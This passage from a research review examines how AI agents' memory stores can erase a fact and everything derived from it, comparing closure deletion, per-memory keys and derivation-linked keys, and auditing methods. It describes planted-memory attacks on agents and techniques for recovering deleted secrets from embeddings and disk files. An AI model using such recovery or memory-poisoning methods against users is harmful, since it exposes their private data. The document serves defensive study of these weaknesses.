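| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 62% |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 76% |
| MemoryArena, new tool version | 17.0% | 18.4% | 64% |

MemoRepair restores nearly as many memories as attempting every repair, at 57–76% of the cost. But even attempting every repair restores less than half of the affected memories, and hardly any after a deletion in MemoryArena. Some of this loss is desirable, because a memory that depended on the deleted item has lost its basis, and the operator wouldn't want the software to reconstruct it.

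Rebuilding also improved the agent's work only modestly. On the paper's own task measure, which estimates the damage from missing or outdated memories, rebuilding was 0.2 to 1.4 points better out of 100 than removing the affected memories alone. An operator who wants to save money could reasonably stop after the first stage.

That first stage matters much more. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 70–94% of the affected memories in use. MemoRepair left none in use, but its design guarantees this if the provenance graph is complete.

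When the researchers hid 1% of the links in the graph, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed in use, and when they hid 5%, 61.8% did. Small gaps probably do so much harm because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. *MemTX* (2026), a similar design, has the same weakness, because it never repairs a memory whose origin the software failed to record.

Withdrawing a memory takes it out of use but leaves it in storage. Ameur and colleagues point out that MemoRepair therefore doesn't protect against someone who later steals the storage. Their own method makes the affected memories unreadable and can then rewrite them from what remains, using one model call per affected session or window of messages.

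### Recovering from a corrupted memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent has already acted on a bad memory. The study uses 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with a wrong final answer caused by one or more faulty memories. An attacker had planted some of the memories. Others were out of date, belonged to another user, or came from a faulty summary. Each repair method received a list of the faulty memories, so the study doesn't cover finding them.

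Their method traces which claims, plans and tool calls depended on the faulty memories. It keeps those that have other support and reruns only the ones needed for the final answer. To test whether a repair lasted, the researchers gave the user's last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory. The fourth column below combines the second and third.

| Repair | Correct answer | Of those, wrong again later | Correct both times | Good memories kept | Model calls |
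|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete all memories that the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model decide what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerun every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

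Emptying the store, the memory equivalent of a full reset, fixed fewer than half of the cases. It removed the faulty memories along with the good ones that the agent needed to answer correctly, and it didn't correct the false claims that the agent had already made during the task. In a second set of 50 cases, most with several planted memories, emptying the store fixed 6%, compared with 68% for the selective method.

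The selective method gives the most correct answers at first, but many of them later become wrong again. It was weakest on outdated memories, where 78.1% of the repaired cases went wrong again. Letting a model decide what to redo does slightly better over both rounds. Rerunning everything does clearly better, but takes more than four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably worth making if a mistake would be serious.

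All of these results come from a single run per method on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model might well be better at deciding what to redo, which could change the ranking.

The study also shows why a method for correcting errors can't simply be reused for forgetting. Wang and colleagues keep an affected memory if at least one unaffected source supports it, even if that source supports only part of the memory. Under this rule, 141 of 143 derived memories stayed in use. That may be a sensible compromise for a travel plan with one wrong detail. But suppose Alice's daily summary draws on her calendar and her message about the door code. The calendar would count as independent support, so the summary would stay in use with the door code 74200 still in it.

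## Which memory designs let an operator erase a fact and everything derived from it?

When an operator corrects a mistake, the software can reasonably keep a memory that still has one good source. But when the operator wants to erase a door code, the software has to treat every memory that drew on the message containing it as one that might reveal the code. There is little research on this kind of deletion. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 112 address recoverability, but nearly all of those concern unlearning in a model's weights, not deletion that spreads through an agent's memory.

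For each of five designs, the table shows what happens to Alice's message, the copies the agent made from it, and old bytes on disks and in backups. The last column gives the strongest of the four standards (silence, out of reach, unreadable, never seen) that each design can meet for the door code.

| What the software does | The message | The agent's copies | Old bytes and backups | Standard for the code |
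|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record | Gone from search | Still in use | Readable | None |
| Deletes the fact from every store | Gone from search | Gone where the software recognises them | Readable | Out of reach, if it misses no copy |
| Deletes the closure | Gone from search | Gone from search | Readable | Out of reach |
| Destroys a key for each memory or period | Unreadable | Still in use | Message unreadable, copies readable | None |
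| Destroys a key on which all the copies' keys depend | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable |

Separate keys protect the message from a thief but leave the copies in use, so they erase the whole fact less effectively than closure deletion on an ordinary disk. All five rows are also based on the assumption that Alice never repeated the code and that no clues to it remain. *MemCut* treats closure deletion as only a baseline for this reason, and most of the secrets in the paper survived it.

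### From one record to every store

Deleting a single record usually changes little. After Zhao and colleagues invalidated items in six existing memory systems, 92–99.7% of the agents' later actions still relied on the invalid information.

One improvement is to delete the fact from every store: messages, facts, summaries, embeddings and caches. In the canary experiment by Chen and colleagues, cleaning the summaries as well as the messages reduced recovery to zero. ForgetAgent, a 2026 design described by Ameur and colleagues, deletes across the layers of an agent's memory and issues a receipt for each deletion. A receipt helps show that the operator acted on a request, but it can't cover a paraphrase that the software missed, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the store.

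Even keeping a complete list of stores is difficult. According to Mem0's *SDK & Tools* release notes, the reset command in its open-source memory layer dropped the history table but left stored messages behind until a fix in June 2026. Another fix that month corrected a bulk delete that stopped at the first error, leaving part of the data in place.

Since April 2026, new memories in Mem0 no longer overwrite old ones. If Alice changes her code from 74218 to 74200, the store can hold both, and deleting the new one may bring the old one back into search results. In May, Mem0 added an option to delete the older versions of a memory along with the current one, but it is off by default.

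### Deleting everything written with the message in view

Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* proposes DeLLM, a system that sits between the user and the model, stores every message and keeps a provenance graph. The graph lets DeLLM find copies of a fact without having to recognise them. When DeLLM deletes a message, it also deletes every reply that the message taints, directly or through a chain of other replies.

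Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" in message 1 and then asks three questions, in messages 3, 5 and 7. The model has message 1 in view when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but it writes reply 6 with only question 5 in view. Deleting message 1 also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8, while reply 6 and all three questions stay.

An ordinary chat assistant always has the latest exchange in its context, so deleting a message and everything derived from it would mean deleting every later reply. To avoid this, DeLLM starts a new model session for each question and supplies at most five stored messages, chosen by how closely their meaning matches the question, not by how recent they are. Supplying fewer messages each time means that a later deletion removes fewer replies.

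This restraint has a mixed effect on accuracy. On questions about long conversations between two people, DeLLM with gpt-4.1-nano answered 79% correctly, compared with 84% when the model had the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, the figures were 69% and 76%. But on 440 facts about fictional authors, DeLLM did better (89% against 68% with gpt-4.1-nano, and 84% against 82% with gpt-5-nano), probably because the right fact was easier to find among five messages than among hundreds.

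The next table shows how deletion affected DeLLM's accuracy. The middle column gives the score of a model with no memory, which could only guess.

| Facts and model | Deleted facts, before → after | No memory | Other facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts, gpt-4.1-nano | 100% → 2.5% | 1% | 100% → 100% |
| Personal facts, gpt-5-nano | 100% → 2.5% | 1.7% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Fictional authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 95% → 27.5% | 32.5% | 83.5% → 89.3% |
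| Fictional authors, gpt-5-nano | 92.5% → 37.5% | 35% | 76.3% → 85.3% |

The scores of 27.5% and 37.5% are about what a model gets without ever having had the facts, so they don't show that erasure failed. Ohrimenko also checked the stored messages by hand and found none that still contained the answers.

On 20 of the personal records, deleting by similarity alone matched DeLLM's deletion rate only when the threshold was so loose that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell to 25.8%.

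These deletions were fairly easy because the users' statements were separate facts and each request identified the statement to remove. In a real conversation, the user's other messages may contain clues to the deleted fact that the graph doesn't link to it.

### Lineage in a working product

OpenClaw's forget command, which removes the memories that came from chosen sessions, is a deployed version of closure deletion. When OpenClaw merges several memories, the new entry inherits the origins of all of them. OpenClaw tracks these origins in ordinary code, so a model can't erase them when it rewrites an entry.

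The command removes an entry completely if even one of its origins is in a chosen session, so OpenClaw doesn't have to trust a model to cut the right words from it. The drawback is that an operator can select only sessions, not individual facts. Erasing a door code would also erase every other tracked memory that drew on the session the code came from. The command can also miss handwritten notes, direct edits to memory files and entries from before the tracking began, because these may have no recorded origin.

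*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a design that counts how many other items depend on each memory. It deletes memories that nothing else depends on and marks shared ones as invalid without deleting them. A blocklist keeps forgotten content out of search results.

None of these methods meets the standard of making the text unreadable. A blocklist leaves the text in place, and Ohrimenko's definition of deletion also covers marking a message as unavailable. Software that deletes the entry still leaves traces.

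### What stays on the disk

Many agents store their memory in SQLite, a small database that runs inside another program. SQLite can leave deleted rows in free pages. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in messages, deleted the messages, and found all 35 secrets when they searched the raw files.

Mem0 2.2.1 had the same problem when run with its default storage on a local machine. The researchers gave it six messages containing three secrets, including a door code, and it wrote 11 memories. Following the ordinary procedure, they searched for the topics to be forgotten and deleted the three memories that matched. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but the files still contained all three. Some were in free space in the search index, and others were in the history table, which keeps the text of deleted memories. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets were still in the history file after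 20 deletions.

In *Remove Memories Safely*, Mem0 tells developers that deletion satisfies erasure requests under European and Californian privacy law, and that they can verify it by repeating the search. That check would have passed in Ameur and colleagues' test. Mem0 also promises "absolute physical data removal" on a marketing page. The page promotes Mem0's platform, which Ameur and colleagues didn't test, and the promise may not cover the open-source version.

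Embeddings can also remain stored after they are deleted. Most vector databases link each embedding to its nearest neighbours in a graph (called HNSW), and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would break links that other searches need, so databases usually perform a soft delete, which hides the embedding from results but leaves it in the file.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500. They read the index file directly and recovered all 500 deleted embeddings, practically unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read the file format of Weaviate, a third system, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion.

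To turn the embeddings back into text, they used Vec2Text, a model that guesses a sentence, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and revises. How much it recovered depended on the kind of text:

- In 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places.
- In 1,000 made-up patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames, but no birth dates or record numbers.
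- In real notes from intensive care, it recovered almost nothing until the researchers trained it on medical text.

Deletion was less effective for images. The researchers matched the deleted embedding of a face to the right person out of 158 in 99% of cases, using other photos of the same people that were still in the index.

The failure with birth dates and record numbers suggests that Vec2Text would struggle with Alice's door code. An attacker who can guess how she phrased it could do better by embedding the sentence with different codes and checking which result is closest to the original embedding. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 100 candidates for each secret and picked the right one for 26 of 35 soft-deleted messages. Their candidates also differed in an invented name, which probably helped. The right door code might be harder to identify among all 100,000 possibilities.

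Rebuilding the index without the deleted embeddings removes them from the current file. It does nothing about last night's backup.

### A key for each memory or period

Cryptographic erasure gets around the problem of old copies, because free pages and backups then hold only encrypted text.

*MemTrust* (2026) gives each memory its own encryption key and keeps the keys in a hardware-protected part of the processor. The system deletes a memory by destroying its key, and leaves the stored data unchanged. But with billions of embeddings, the keys themselves become a large database.

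Chakraborttii and colleagues instead propose a separate encryption key for each user and time period. When a user asks for a deletion, the software encrypts the affected embeddings, destroys the key and starts a new period. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing afterwards. The software also signs a record of the deletion that an auditor can check.

This design encrypts embeddings only when a deletion request arrives, so earlier backups still hold them in readable form, a weakness the paper acknowledges. The encrypted embeddings also remain in the index as noise. In the paper's test, searches after the deletion found 90.4% of the results they should have, so operators need to clear out the encrypted embeddings from time to time.

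If the software stores encryption keys in SQLite, an ordinary delete also leaves the key in a free page, and a thief who finds it can decrypt everything it protected. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware.

Even perfect key management leaves the agent's own copies readable. *MemTrust* describes background processes that decrypt recent memories, summarize them and save the summaries. If Alice's daily summary has its own key, destroying the key to her original message leaves the summary readable.

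### Keys that follow the derivation

LinEra, designed by Ameur and colleagues, lets an operator erase a fact and everything derived from it by making the key to each derived memory depend on the keys to the memories it was derived from. It uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic construction, to destroy one key out of billions without storing them all.

The keys come from a tree of numbers with one secret number at the top. A one-way function turns each number into two new ones, so anyone who has a number can compute everything below it but nothing above it. In a tree with three rounds, the eight numbers at the bottom serve as keys. To destroy key 4, the software deletes the top number and keeps three others: the number above keys 5 to 8, the number above keys 1 and 2, and key 3. It can still get the other seven keys from these, but nobody can compute key 4. LinEra's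 tree has 32 rounds, enough for about 4.3 billion keys, and each deletion adds at most 32 stored numbers.

For Alice's door code, the method works as follows:

1. The software takes a number from the tree as the key to her message and encrypts the message with it.
2. When the agent writes the fact and the daily summary, the software computes a key for each. It combines the keys to everything the model had in view, including Alice's message, with a fresh number from the tree.
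3. When the agent writes the profile entry from the summary, the software computes its key from the summary's key and another fresh number.
4. When Alice asks the agent to forget her message, the software destroys the message's number in the tree.

In symbols, a derived memory d with parents 1 to m has the key

k_d = H(k₁, …, k_m, r_d)

where H is a one-way function and r_d is the memory's own number from the tree. Without the key to the message, nobody can compute the key to the summary, and without that, nobody can compute the key to the profile entry. The software doesn't need to find these memories, so the deletion also covers copies in backups that the operator can't edit. Because each derived memory has a number of its own, the operator can also erase a false fact, along with anything derived from it, and keep the message it came from.

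The software encrypts the embeddings in small groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. After a deletion, it rebuilds the affected groups without the forgotten memories.

Ameur and colleagues prove that, if the underlying cryptography is sound, the method protects deleted data from a thief who takes all the storage ever written and the system's current secret. But if a backup still holds a copy of the secret from before the deletion, everything that Alice had the agent forget becomes readable again. The secret is only about 95 KB after 100 deletions, so the operator can keep it in secure hardware, away from ordinary backups.

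LinEra also comes closer to the never-seen standard than one might expect from an encryption scheme. The agent's note "no key reminders needed" doesn't contain the code, but the model wrote it while Alice's message was in its context. The note's key therefore depends on the message's key, and the note becomes unreadable along with the rest. Closure deletion would remove it for the same reason.

Neither method covers a session that is still running, where the operator would need a reset or selective replay. They also don't remove what Alice later wrote in response to the agent. The proof assumes her messages are independent of each other, which is rarely true in a conversation.

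### The test with 71 secrets

Ameur and colleagues compared the designs by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write the memory for ten long conversations from LoCoMo. The conversations had 5,953 turns (single messages) in 272 sessions, and 71 turns contained a planted secret, such as a door code and a building manager's name. After the agent forgot those 71 turns, an attacker received every file and the current keys.

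An attack counted as successful if the attacker found the exact secret in a readable memory or in the raw bytes, picked the right sentence out of 100 by its embedding, or found a readable derived memory that mentioned the secret's topic. The table shows the results for memories written from whole sessions and for memories written from windows of four turns.

| Method | Recovered, whole sessions | Recovered, four-turn windows |
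|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion of the message | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| A key for each memory, or for each period | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| LinEra, guessing the parents | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| LinEra, counting everything in view as a parent | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

Of the 67 secrets recovered despite separate keys, 60 appeared word for word in a derived memory. For the other seven, the attacker had only a mention of the topic or an embedding match. Separate keys would therefore do only slightly better under a stricter definition of recovery.

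The two versions of LinEra differ in how they choose a memory's parents. The first infers them from similarity, picking the three items in the model's context whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's. With whole sessions, it missed the link for 13 secrets, and their topics leaked. The second, which the paper calls the sound rule, counts every item in the model's context as a parent. It can't miss an influence as long as the software has access to the whole prompt, but a tool that reads memory by another route would bypass it.

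The comparison is a little unfair to separate keys, because the software destroyed only the key to the forgotten message. If the operator also had a provenance graph built with the sound rule, they could look up every descendant and destroy its key too. I expect that combination would leak nothing either. So most of the gap between 67 and zero probably comes from tracking derivation, and the linked keys mainly ensure that no descendant is missed once the software has recorded its parents.

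### What one request takes with it

The sound rule is safe because it treats everything the model had in view as a source for what it wrote, but it can therefore erase notes that didn't use the deleted fact. If the model had Alice's message in view while it wrote a note about her dentist, erasing the message also erases the note.

The cost depends on a memory's fan-in, the number of source records behind it. Suppose users ask the agent to forget a share p of all turns, chosen at random. Each turn survives with probability 1 − p. A derived memory with fan-in f survives only if all f of its sources do, so its chance of surviving is

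(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, the agent loses about 4% of memories with four sources (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 63% of memories with 100 sources (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

In the test with whole sessions, the average fan-in was 181.5, because the model read earlier summaries as well as the new session, and each summary had many sources of its own. Forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. An average LoCoMo conversation has about 600 turns, so roughly six requests would have this effect.

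Applying the formula to the average fan-in of 181.5 would give a loss of 84%. Ameur and colleagues instead apply it to each memory's own fan-in and average the results, which gives 77.2%, closer to what they measured. The two estimates differ because fan-in varies, and memories with few sources survive much more often than the average fan-in would suggest.

With four-turn windows and no earlier summaries in view, the average fan-in was 3.8. The formula predicted a loss of 3.8%, which matched the measured loss.

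The next table shows the effect on the agent's answers. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers scored only questions whose evidence the user hadn't asked the agent to forget, so a perfect system would lose no points.

| Memory written from | Turns forgotten | Derived memories lost | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
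| Whole sessions | 1% | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Whole sessions | 10% | 99.6% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four-turn windows | 1% | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Four-turn windows | 10% | 32.7% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

With whole sessions, rewriting the lost memories from the surviving turns fully restored the answers after 1% of turns were removed. Rewriting the memories for 169 of the 272 sessions took 19 minutes on one data-centre GPU. That seems practical for an occasional erasure request, but a service with many users would do better to collect requests and handle them in a single rewrite.

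Rewriting requires the surviving messages, so an operator who deletes transcripts once the agent has summarized them has to accept the drop from 27.8 to 13.8. Keeping the original messages searchable also reduces the loss before any rewriting. In a test with a smaller model, forgetting 1% of turns reduced the share of questions for which a search found the right session from 63.2% to 18.9% when the store held only derived memories. When the store also held the original messages, the share fell from 79.5% to 70.2%.

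Forgetting did less damage when histories were shorter. On LongMemEval, where the average fan-in was 11.1, forgetting 1% of turns erased 10.4% of the derived memories and lowered F1 by less than a point.

Existing software isn't designed for this kind of erasure. Each time Mem0 extracts memories, it shows its model the last ten messages and related older memories. When Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to Mem0 and forgot the messages containing secrets, 1 of 11 memories survived in the shorter run and 3 of 130 in the longer one.

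### Writing memory from short windows

An operator can choose the fan-in by choosing how much the model reads when it writes a memory. Ameur and colleagues varied this on two conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Turns in view | Average fan-in | Lost when 1% of turns go | F1 before forgetting | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 | 409 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 | 214 |
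| 8 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 | 116 |
| 16 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 | 70 |
| Whole session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 | 38 |

The agent gave better answers with short windows even before anyone asked it to forget anything, so privacy and usefulness didn't conflict in this test. The main drawback was that short windows required more model calls, though each call was much shorter.

I doubt the advantage in answers is equally large everywhere. Small models are poor at condensing a long session, and a four-turn window leaves little to condense. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between windows and sessions had already shrunk to four points (31.8 against 27.8), and a current frontier model might close it. A model that reads four turns at a time also can't notice that something Alice said in June contradicts what she said in March. An agent that needs such connections has to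 make them when it answers a question, or accept a higher fan-in for the few memories that combine months of conversation.

Short windows are also riskier without a way to trace derivation, because the model copies more details word for word. Separate keys leaked all 11 secrets planted in these two conversations when the windows were two turns long, compared with seven when they covered whole sessions.

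## How can an operator check that the knowledge is gone, and what does checking cost?

Even a careful deletion can leave behind a paraphrase, a clue or a copy that the software didn't track. Suppose the operator has erased Alice's message about her door code and everything the software could trace to it. The operator can check the result by inspecting the store, questioning the agent, or comparing the agent with an otherwise identical one that never saw the message.

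| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the store | Whether the code is in the files, rows and indexes that the operator examines | Whether the code survives elsewhere, or whether other records let someone work it out |
| Questioning the agent | That the agent can still give the code, if it does | That the agent can't give the code, if it doesn't |
| Comparing with a twin | Whether having seen the message still changes what the agent says or does | Whether the code is still on a disk |

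### Inspecting the store

Inspection can find copies that the agent never uses, such as a row in a history table. But it covers only the places the operator looks, and a search for the exact code misses other spellings and paraphrases.

Before a deletion, OpenClaw lets the operator preview the entries that it can trace to the chosen sessions. The preview also lists files that the agent edited directly and entries with no recorded origin, which a person has to review. After the deletion, the operator runs the preview again. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an empty preview doesn't guarantee that nothing related remains. Each preview covers only one agent and omits untracked paraphrases and outside backups.

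*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that issues a receipt for each deletion. After each store deletes its copy and returns a result, the software queries the underlying tables again to confirm that the copy is gone. The receipt confirms the deletion only if every store passes, and it doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. On current databases, the software seals the receipt with a secret key so the operator can detect later tampering. An outsider would need the same key to check the seal, and anyone with the key could forge a receipt.

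The design in *LEDGER* (2026) replaces a deleted fact with a tombstone, a marker that doesn't contain the fact. The memory no longer returns the fact, but the operator still has to clear earlier snapshots, saved responses and run logs separately.

### Questioning the agent

If the agent answers "74200", the code is not gone. An answer of "I don't know" is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the agent's search may have missed a record that another question would find. *MemCut* measures this gap with its hidden-risk share. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so a fact can be missing from one reply and present in the next.

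Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, measured how rarely a model may reveal a stored fact. He or she gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, facts about fictional authors in its context, told it to withhold them, and drew 200 answers to each of 18 questions. At least one answer to every question contained the exact phrase from the record. But for a question about how one author's parents had influenced his writing, only 10 of the 200 answers contained it.

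If each answer reveals a fact with probability p, the chance that n independent answers reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In this example, p = 5%, so a single answer has a 5% chance of exposing the leak. An auditor needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of exposing it.

Lin and colleagues ask evaluators to set a limit on exposure. If that limit is 1%, the same formula shows that the operator needs about 300 answers in a row without a leak to be 95% confident of meeting it. That confidence applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

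Repeating a question doesn't help if the agent always answers it the same way. The models in *AfterDeleteBench* had no randomness in their answers, and 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question. Yet auditing strategies that could ask up to ten questions recovered from 55.0% to 73.5% of the same 200 secrets, so choosing a good first question probably mattered more than asking many. Raeesi and Roed found that the phrasing of a question had little effect on how many deleted facts came back, so wording may matter less once the supporting records are gone.

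### Comparing the agent with a twin

Questioning an agent can't by itself show where an answer came from. *AfterDeleteBench* therefore ran every test twice, using invented user profiles that each had a secret code. In one run, the agent received a message containing the code, and the software combined the agent's records into a summary and then deleted the message. In the other run, a neutral message replaced the secret one, and everything else stayed the same. The auditor then asked both agents for the code.

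The measure is the difference between the two recovery rates:

exposure effect = recovery after exposure and deletion − recovery without exposure

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one direct question after the deletion recovered 68.0% of 200 secrets, while the same question recovered none from the twins. On another 200 profiles with unfamiliar wording and vocabulary, the recovery rate was 64.0%, and again zero for the twins. The twins' results rule out lucky guesses and background knowledge as explanations. When the memory held only the original messages and no summary, deletion reduced recovery to zero.

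The overall figure of two thirds combines two very different results. In the first set, the question recovered 136 of the 150 secrets that at least one record stated in full, but none of the 50 whose parts were in separate records.

The researchers then tested separate parts more directly. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number. The memory held these in separate records, and the model had a public rule for combining them. The models reconstructed 62–99% of the secrets, even though none was stored whole. The rate depended on the model (Qwen, Mistral 7B or Phi-3 Medium) and the set of profiles. When the researchers left out the number, no model gave a complete secret, but the replies still revealed the region and the word in at least 66% of cases. Likewise, an audit that counts only complete codes would record no leak if an agent revealed just the first three digits of Alice's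 code.

These recovery rates probably don't carry over to ordinary agents, because the summary repeated the messages word for word and, in the main test, the software showed the model its entire memory. The rates also don't show how much the deletion achieved, because the experiment had no agent that kept the message. If such an agent had also answered only 68% of the questions, deleting the message would have achieved nothing. BEMULA's control version, in which nobody asks the agent to forget, provides that comparison. A full audit would use three agents: one that still has the fact, one whose copy was deleted, and one that never saw it.

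To build the twin for a real deletion, the operator would need to rerun everything the agent has done since Alice's message. It is far easier to build the twin in advance with a made-up code and test the deletion procedure on that code. This shows whether the procedure works in general, but not whether it removed every copy of Alice's code.

### Small differences from the twin

An agent can stop giving a deleted answer and still differ from an identical agent that never saw it. Ramesh added a component to Gemma 3 that lets the software exclude one exchange's stored keys and values from what the model reads. In a technical check, the edited memory almost perfectly matched a fresh calculation on the remaining entries. But those entries may carry traces of the deleted exchange, so Ramesh also rebuilt the memory from the conversation with that exchange removed.

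In one example, a user mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. After the software deleted the update, the model answered $350,000 with both the edited and the rebuilt memory. An audit with "I don't know" as the expected answer would have marked this correct answer as a failure.

Across 96 conversations, the model gave the deleted answer in 15 with the edited memory and in 13 with the rebuilt one. When Ramesh only instructed it to forget, it gave the answer in 54. Without comparing against the rebuilt memory, an operator might attribute all 15 to a failed deletion, although some of those answers can come from the remaining messages or the model's training.

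Finer tests did find differences. In a pilot with 16 conversations, the edit made the deleted answer less likely than in the rebuilt memory. Making an answer too unlikely can also reveal it. If an agent will guess any door code except 74200, someone who can compare it with a twin could work out which code it once held.

Ramesh also ran an attack that uses the model's probabilities to guess whether the memory once held a record. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When each of the 16 records was scored separately, the attack beat 0.5 on all of them, with a median of 0.67. Pooling the results gave 0.517, which is close to chance. An operator who looks only at the pooled score could therefore miss a leak that affects every record a little.

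### How scoring can hide a leak

A scoring mistake can make a leak look like forgetting. *AfterDeleteBench* originally told the models to put the answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program read a different field. Mistral and Phi-3 both had measured recovery rates of zero. In a later test with 104 profiles, the researchers kept the full replies and found the secret in 77 of Mistral's and 78 of Phi-3's, although the official score was still zero. After they corrected the requested format, the measured rates rose to 72.1% and 75.0%. The zeros in the first runs remain unexplained because nobody kept those replies.

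Exact matching causes a similar problem. In Ramesh's test, one record said that a parent's expertise had "significantly shaped" the author's writing. The model replied that the expertise had "greatly influenced" the writing. An exact-match check would miss this reply, although it reveals the same fact.

To catch such cases, Ramesh had a language model check every long-conversation answer that had passed a text search. A person who didn't know which method had produced each answer then read the 19 answers the model had flagged and 19 it hadn't. This review confirmed one more disclosure for the edited memory, besides the 14 the search had found. It found no paraphrases, but 19 unflagged answers were too few to show how many the model had missed.

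Even a flexible text search can't find an influence that the agent never puts into words. In the revoked-preference test, for example, the agents kept avoiding a provider without giving the reason. To detect this kind of influence, the operator has to compare the agent's behavior with its twin's.

### Why a filter on new writes can't erase old ones

An agent that reveals a deleted secret during an audit may also save it again. *AfterDeleteBench* therefore separately measures whether the auditor recovers the secret, whether the recovered answer gets back into memory, and whether the agent reveals the secret in a fresh session.

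One safeguard is a filter that stores a fingerprint of each deleted secret and blocks any new memory that matches it. The table shows the results for Qwen on the first 200 profiles, with an auditor that followed a fixed script.

| What the operator does | Secret recovered in the audit | Written back to memory | Given in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the message | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
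| Deletes the message and filters new writes | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Deletes the message and rebuilds the summary without it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter blocked every attempt to write the secret back, but the old summary still contained it, so the agent could reveal it in a new session. Rebuilding the summary removed the secret, though this depends on a complete record of which messages went into each summary.

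The agent gave the secret more often with the filter on (68.0% against 51.0%), which is odd, but the scoring probably explains this too. In a later test with the corrected format, allowing the write raised Qwen's recall in a fresh session from 64 to 76 out of 76 cases. When the researchers asked for the old format with the same stored memories, measured recall fell from 72 to 55, even though all 76 replies contained the secret in both conditions. For Mistral and Phi-3, writing the secret back made little consistent difference.

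The filter also compares exact text, so it would block "74200" and let "742 00" through.

### Reviewing what the agent saves

An operator can review memories before the agent saves them, or check the memory files regularly, rather than wait for a deletion request. Keeping fewer unnecessary memories leaves the operator less to find and delete later.

*Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) explains that reviewing memory updates is difficult because the reviewer has to accept real changes and refuse planted ones. For example, "Alice's door code is now 74200" is a useful update if Alice wrote it, but it may be an attack if it came from a web page. Ordinary memory benchmarks contain no attacks, so a system that saves everything can score well on them.

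*ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines two measures that capture both kinds of mistake. Admission precision is the share of saved memories that are correct, and admission recall is the share of correct candidates that the system saves. Suppose an agent proposes 100 memories, of which 90 are correct, and the reviewer approves 72 correct ones and 2 wrong ones. Precision is 97% (72 of 74), but recall is only 80% (72 of 90) because the reviewer rejected 18 correct memories. Benchmarks come with labels showing which memories are correct, but in real use someone would have to check a sample.

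An agent that reads the same false claim on three pages that copied it from one another has only one piece of evidence, so repetition is a poor substitute for checking. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes a review process that accounts for such dependence, looks for counterevidence and can refer a case for further review. The process reduced wrongly saved memories in the paper's own tests, but human judges found that automatic approval was still unreliable when the evidence came from messy records of an agent's work.

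People can review an agent's memories. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which humans check proposed memories before the software freezes them. They also cite experiments in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. A reviewer can catch this only by comparing the note with the user's original message, so the operator has to keep the message at least until the review.

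Automatic checks can also block good memories. OpenClaw records a fingerprint of each main memory file after every tracked write. If the operator corrects a typo in a text editor, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent's next tracked write marks the file as untrusted. The software then stops loading the file automatically, and later tracked writes don't restore its status. This protects the agent from unexplained edits, but a harmless correction can leave it without everything in the file until someone notices the warning in the log.

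Lin and colleagues also require a minimum score on permitted tasks that depend on memory, so that an agent can't pass by remembering nothing. The minimum must be higher than the same agent's score with its memory switched off.

### What the checks cost

Checking can take longer than deleting. On short records in Ramesh's tests, rebuilding the unmodified model's memory without the deleted exchange took a median of 0.7 seconds, and scoring four test questions took 8.1 seconds. With the added component, the edit took 25.1 seconds and scoring the questions took 11.9 seconds. The component also made the 4-billion-parameter model 1.9% worse at predicting ordinary text and the 12-billion-parameter model 11.7% worse.

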